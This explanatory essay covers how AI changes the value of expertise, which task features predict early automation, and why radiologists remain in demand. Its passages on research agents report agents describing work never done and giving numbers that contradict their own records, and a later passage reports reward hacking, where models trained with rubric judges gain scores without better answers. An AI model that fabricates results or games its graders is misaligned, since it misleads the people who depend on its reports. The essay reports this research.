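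Both models also compare fixed levels of AI, although AI can pass through several levels during one person's career. In the example above, someone with knowledge 0.9 earns 1.14 without AI, 1.65 when independent AI has knowledge 0.425, and 1.03 when it has knowledge 0.85. A person could reasonably train for a job that AI makes more valuable, then lose the whole gain as AI improves. If the AI's knowledge reaches 1, even the most knowledgeable people earn less than they would without AI.

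Coding agents have improved quickly. According to Quispe and Xu, models resolved about 2% of test tasks from real software projects in late 2023 and more than 70% in May 2025, though the later figure is for a set of tasks that people had checked for quality. Autor and Thompson give the example of chess and Go, where teams of humans and computers briefly did better than either alone, until the computers improved and human partners no longer helped.

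Ide and Talamàs's model doesn't let people learn, so it can't show where future solvers will come from. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models experts who can give simple tasks to novices or to machines. Sufficiently skilled experts give machines every task the machines can do, even if novices work for free, because the machines produce more. Novices who accept low pay in return for training may therefore still not find a place unless they can pay for one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly warns that automating entry-level work destroys the process that produces future experts.

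New kinds of work could offset some of these losses. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* argues that new work creates demand for expertise that few people have yet, so it pays more. It reports that factories built during the Second World War seem to have moved local workers into better-paid work that needed more expertise. But Autor and Thompson note that the people who benefit from new expertise are usually not those whose old expertise has lost its value.

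### Who gains does not determine what AI automates first

Both models assume that a machine can do certain tasks and show who gains as a result, but they don't explain why it can do those tasks and not others. In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI can solve every problem up to a chosen level of difficulty and none above it. An AI that could prove major theorems in this model could therefore also make an acceptable advertisement for a tree-care company, unless the advertisement were the harder problem.

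In Autor and Thompson's formal model, automation starts with the least expert tasks, but they chose that order and note that the model allows any other. They write in a later essay that automation has not always started with simple work. In the early 19th century, factories quickly put the workshops of skilled handloom weavers out of business and left people with the simple, exhausting work of feeding the machines.

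The order can reverse within one job. At Amazon, inventory systems took over much of the thinking in warehouse work and left the physical tasks to people, which made the jobs easier to enter. The company now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots. The remaining jobs could become fewer, more technical and better paid. Autor and Thompson's model can explain why pay might fall in the first stage and rise in the second, but not why software could keep track of boxes long before robots could handle them.

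## Which features of a task predict early automation

In July 2026, the best AI agents could not make an acceptable advertisement for a tree-care company, but in October AI solved more than 200 open problems in mathematics. How hard the tasks are for people doesn't explain this order. The table compares six kinds of work on seven features that explain more of it. The entries describe typical commissions in 2026, and individual jobs vary a lot.

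| Work | Can the brief state the whole job? | Can the buyer judge the result on sight? | Can a machine check it? | Cost of an unnoticed fault | Does AI produce the needed file? | Examples to learn from | Who is legally responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Rarely | Mostly | Only size and format | Usually low, but high if it infringes someone's rights | Flat pictures yes, layered files less often | Very many | Usually whoever publishes it |
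| Copywriting | Often | Style yes, facts less so | Only spelling and length | Usually low | Yes | Very many | Usually whoever publishes it |
| Translation | Mostly, since the original text is given | Not without knowing the language | Partly | Very low to very high | Yes | Very many for major languages, few for small ones | Usually the client, sometimes a certified translator |
| Code | For rewrites and small programs | Only what appears on screen | Often, with good tests | Very low to very high | Yes | Very many | Usually whoever sells or runs it |
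| 3D and architectural work | Rarely | Pictures yes, models and plans no | Partly, such as dimensions | Low for a picture, very high for a building | Pictures yes, accurate models often no | Far fewer than for pictures | Often a licensed professional, for building plans |
| Mathematics | Yes, for a stated problem | No | Yes, if written in Lean | Usually little money, but it can mislead later work | Yes | Many proofs, but none for open problems | Usually nobody, though authors risk their reputation |

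Illustration and mathematics have almost opposite entries, yet people can now order both from AI. No single column can therefore explain the order.

### How much the brief has to say

A complete brief is one reason coding agents do better at rewriting an existing program, such as Bun, than at building a new product.

AI reached illustration early even though clients can rarely describe a picture fully, since they can easily recognise a bad picture and have it replaced. A complete brief is necessary only for tasks where bad drafts are hard to recognise or replace.

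A vague brief can also make work harder to check. *QUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training language models, finds that open-ended requests lead to vague grading criteria that do little to distinguish better answers from worse ones. Its method makes each request more specific before grading. For example, a grader would struggle to judge a response to a request for "something about our new shoe", but could easily check whether a 50-word description mentions the shoe's weight and price.

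### Whether the buyer can judge the result

Copywriting and translation are similar in most respects. AI has learned both from enormous amounts of text, and clients usually want a plain document. AI does much of the drafting in both trades, but translators have kept more of the checking because their clients often can't read the result. A shop owner who orders a product description can read it and decide whether to use it.

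A missed mistake can cost more in one translation than in another of the same length. Suppose 1% of machine translations contain a serious mistake that the client can't see. If a mistake on a restaurant menu costs $50, the risk adds an average of 50 cents to the cost of each machine translation. If a mistake in a surgical consent form costs a hospital $100,000, the risk adds $1,000. It therefore makes sense for the hospital to pay a translator, but probably not for the restaurant.

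This reasoning assumes that the buyer bears the harm from mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that companies may find it profitable to use AI whose work they can't afford to check, because they keep the savings while other people suffer much of the harm. Expensive checking may then make automation more dangerous without delaying it.

### What a machine check adds

Machine checking helps both the client and the company that trains the AI. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer can run enormous numbers of attempts if a program can score them, as with tested code or a proof in Lean, but not if an expert needs an hour to score each one. Machine checking can also make up for a lack of examples. Nobody can show a model the solution to an open problem, but it can practise on problems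 whose answers a computer can check.

Research in the natural sciences, like research in mathematics, takes years of training and ends in a written paper, but a computer can't check most scientific papers. Welleck (2026) reports in *Into the Unknown* that nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers following up on earlier research in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied the research directions and the conditions a good paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The comparison with mathematics isn't perfect, because a scientist must also design experiments and decide when the evidence is strong enough.

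*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) looks for the same pattern across 22 fields. It counts 55 systems that repeatedly use the results of checks to improve an AI system or its work. Fields where work was easier to check had more of these systems (the rank correlation between difficulty of checking and number of systems was −0.75). This link remained after allowing for how capable AI was in each field. Fields where AI was more capable also had more systems, but that link was no longer statistically significant after allowing for difficulty of checking. This is good evidence about where researchers build such systems, but weaker evidence about where clients stop hiring people, because systems that learn from checks need work that can be checked.

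Being able to measure success isn't always enough for a task to be automated early. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent an AI training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The agents could run experiments and measure their progress, but they still had to think of the ideas to test, and the best achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement.

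Agents can also fail to make use of criticism. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of AI use for each. The agents did all the engineering, but the original papers' human authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections, and the agents had mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. Only two papers were tested, and their human authors knew that AI had written the new ones, but a second test on one of the papers, with a different model, had similar problems.

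### File formats and examples

A picture of a planned house and a 3D model of it can come from the same brief, and both can look right on screen. The picture is enough for a client who only needs a brochure, but a builder needs a model with correct measurements that other people can edit. Making one usually means operating specialised software, which agents do badly. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), the tasks agents can manage are 10 to 100 times shorter when they operate software by looking at the screen than when they work with text. An agent that can manage ten hours of text work would therefore manage between six minutes and an hour of screen work.

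This obstacle could disappear quickly, because a software company can let agents control its program through code instead of a mouse. A shortage of examples may last longer. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that leading systems do well on familiar software tests but score at most 37 to 39% on tests of novel research code. Both kinds of test require a program as the answer, so the file format doesn't explain the gap. The research tasks are less similar to what the models have seen, but their instructions also leave out more detail.

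### Where "routine" predicts well

Within one trade, "routine" is a good predictor of early automation when it has its ordinary meaning of work that only has to be good enough. When Google's translation service improved in 2016, freelancers lost more standardised translations than creative ones. Routine commissions usually have many precedents, buyers who are easy to satisfy, and faults that do little harm, so the word covers several columns of the table.

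The economists' sense, work that follows rules, can also be useful. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) calculates where it would pay to replace people with software that recognises images. Airport security screeners are a better candidate than zoologists because they do a standardised task with few categories, while zoologists deal with many more categories and rely on knowledge that is hard to write down. An airport may still want a person to check the scans, since a missed weapon could be disastrous.

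Across trades, judging tasks by how routine they are wrongly predicts early automation for the tree-care advertisement and late automation for the open problems in mathematics. How easy the work is to check explains the mathematics much better. It doesn't explain the advertisement, which a client can judge in a minute but which requires the agent to fit dozens of moving pictures to a voice. Easy checking lets a client discard bad work, but a model still has to produce something good.

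### The dispute over open-ended work

If checking matters so much, AI might keep improving at mathematics and code but make little progress elsewhere. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Part of its evidence is Kirgis and colleagues' study of two research papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also co-wrote that study.

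METR found a similar weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, included tasks requiring judgement. One was to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

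Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, makes the best case against expecting a lasting gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and work that is harder to check. Todd argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on the harder-to-check work, and that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. On one test of judging philosophical arguments, models would match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd also argues that most tasks can be checked to some degree, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. Todd adds that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others.

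Buyers also appear to accept creative work from AI. Todd reports that about 20% of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and that these books brought in about 10% of revenue. By these figures, they earned less than half as much on average as other books, but almost nobody was buying such books in 2023.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for steady progress. Experienced workers rated AI's answers to more than 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from their own occupations. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. For the leading models, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across all the models, success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% for the written tasks in installation, maintenance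 and repair. Few of these tasks have a single right answer, so AI's success extends beyond mathematics and code.

However, Mertens and colleagues measured whether work looked acceptable to an experienced reader. A contract can pass that test and still fail in court years later. Todd's examples have a related weakness, because progress can't be plotted without a way to score the work, so the graphs leave out work that nobody knows how to score.

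Developers are trying to extend training to such work with *rubrics*, lists of written criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reviews their successful use in answering open questions and following complex instructions. But a model can learn to get higher scores from the judge without giving better answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that training with weak judges produced large gains that stronger judges did not confirm. Answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Better judges reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

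Both sides could be right about the facts. If success rose from 40% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 20% to 50% on open-ended ones, the gap would grow from 20 to 40 percentage points even though AI had more than doubled its success on open-ended work. For an illustrator or a lawyer, the 50% matters more than the gap. Easy checking is therefore a good predictor of which work AI does well first, but it gives little reason to expect other work to stay safe from automation for long.

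### Able to do it, used for it, and fewer jobs

Whether AI can do a task, whether buyers will use it for that task, and whether jobs will disappear are separate questions, though people often assume that the first settles the other two. In translation, these changes happened years apart. Professionals were already working with machine drafts in the 2010s, but the number of translators in the United States fell markedly only in the 2020s.

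Which tasks AI can do first depends mainly on the examples available, whether a machine can check the result, and the file formats involved. Test results can still give the wrong impression of how well AI does ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that test trends predict AI can manage with the length it manages inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the predicted length is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. The companies may measure length differently, but real work is also messier than a test that a computer can mark.

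Adoption depends more on the buyer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* points out that the first popular AI products generated chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which users could check in seconds. Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI improves. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is especially slow where mistakes endanger people. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

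Jobs shrink first where people sell one task at a time, as freelance writers do. An employee who writes product descriptions may also run the website and answer customers, so the employer still needs that person even if AI can write the descriptions. Mathematicians have similar protection, because universities also pay them to teach.

### Why hospitals still want radiologists

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would soon do the job better. AI has improved diagnosis and the sorting of urgent scans, according to Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). Yet the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, and demand was growing fast, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.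 In October 2026, Neiman Health Policy Institute's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* described rising use of scans, heavier workloads for radiologists and growing concern about patients' access to care.

Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News that software for detecting disease can slow radiologists down because they have to check which of its detections are real. Experienced programmers had the same problem with AI-written code in early 2025.

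Legal responsibility also slows automation. In the United States, a doctor normally signs the report on a scan and is responsible for it, and regulators have approved most imaging software to assist doctors rather than replace them. Anyone can generate a picture of a house for a brochure, but plans for a building permit often need the signature of a licensed professional, who can lose that licence over a serious mistake.

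However, requiring a radiologist's signature protects the role better than it protects the number of jobs. If checking the software's reading took a quarter of the time of a full reading, each radiologist could sign four times as many reports under the same law. Hospitals would then need far fewer radiologists unless they did many more scans. But liability discourages doctors from signing without looking properly, which limits how much time the software can save.

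The company MedScout concludes from its own data that insurers' payments determine which imaging AI becomes widespread (Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026)). A hospital may therefore leave an accurate program unused because nobody pays for it. MedScout also concludes that a shortage of radiologists leads hospitals to buy AI for extra capacity rather than to replace anyone.

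Radiologists have other tasks, such as advising colleagues about which scan to order. Some do interventional work, using scans to guide procedures such as opening a blocked artery. But the share who did no interventional work rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). For that half, other tasks offer less protection from automation than people often assume.

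Growing demand for scans is probably the most important reason for the shortage of radiologists. Liability and radiologists' other tasks would explain why some remain, but not why hospitals want more. Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians. That shortage is not evidence about AI, because technicians position patients and operate the scanners, and software that reads scans could not replace them. Faster reading could even create more work for them.

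### When lower prices keep people employed

The amount of human work in a trade is the number of orders multiplied by the hours people spend on each. If AI halves the hours per order, everyone stays employed only if clients place twice as many orders.

Suppose clients buy 1,000 pictures of planned buildings a year. Each takes ten hours of work at $50 an hour and has $100 of other costs, so it sells for $600. AI then cuts the work to five hours, and competition lowers the price to $350. If clients still spend $600,000 a year, they can buy about 1,714 pictures, which take about 8,570 hours, 14% less than the original 10,000. To keep all 10,000 hours, clients would have to buy 2,000 pictures and spend $700,000. The 42% price cut would therefore have to double the number of orders, because AI cuts the hours per picture by 50%.

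Demand is most likely to grow this much if high prices had kept many buyers away and each buyer can use more than one of the product. Unlike logos, custom software could be such a market, since many small businesses have never been able to afford it. Lower prices may not explain much of the growth in medical scans, since insured patients often pay only part of the cost and an ageing population needs more scans anyway.

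The extra orders must also go to people. If clients got half of the 2,000 pictures directly from AI, only 5,000 hours of human work would remain, even though the number of pictures had doubled. Patients can't easily bypass radiologists this way. They can upload a scan to a chatbot, but a surgeon will still want a radiologist's report before operating.
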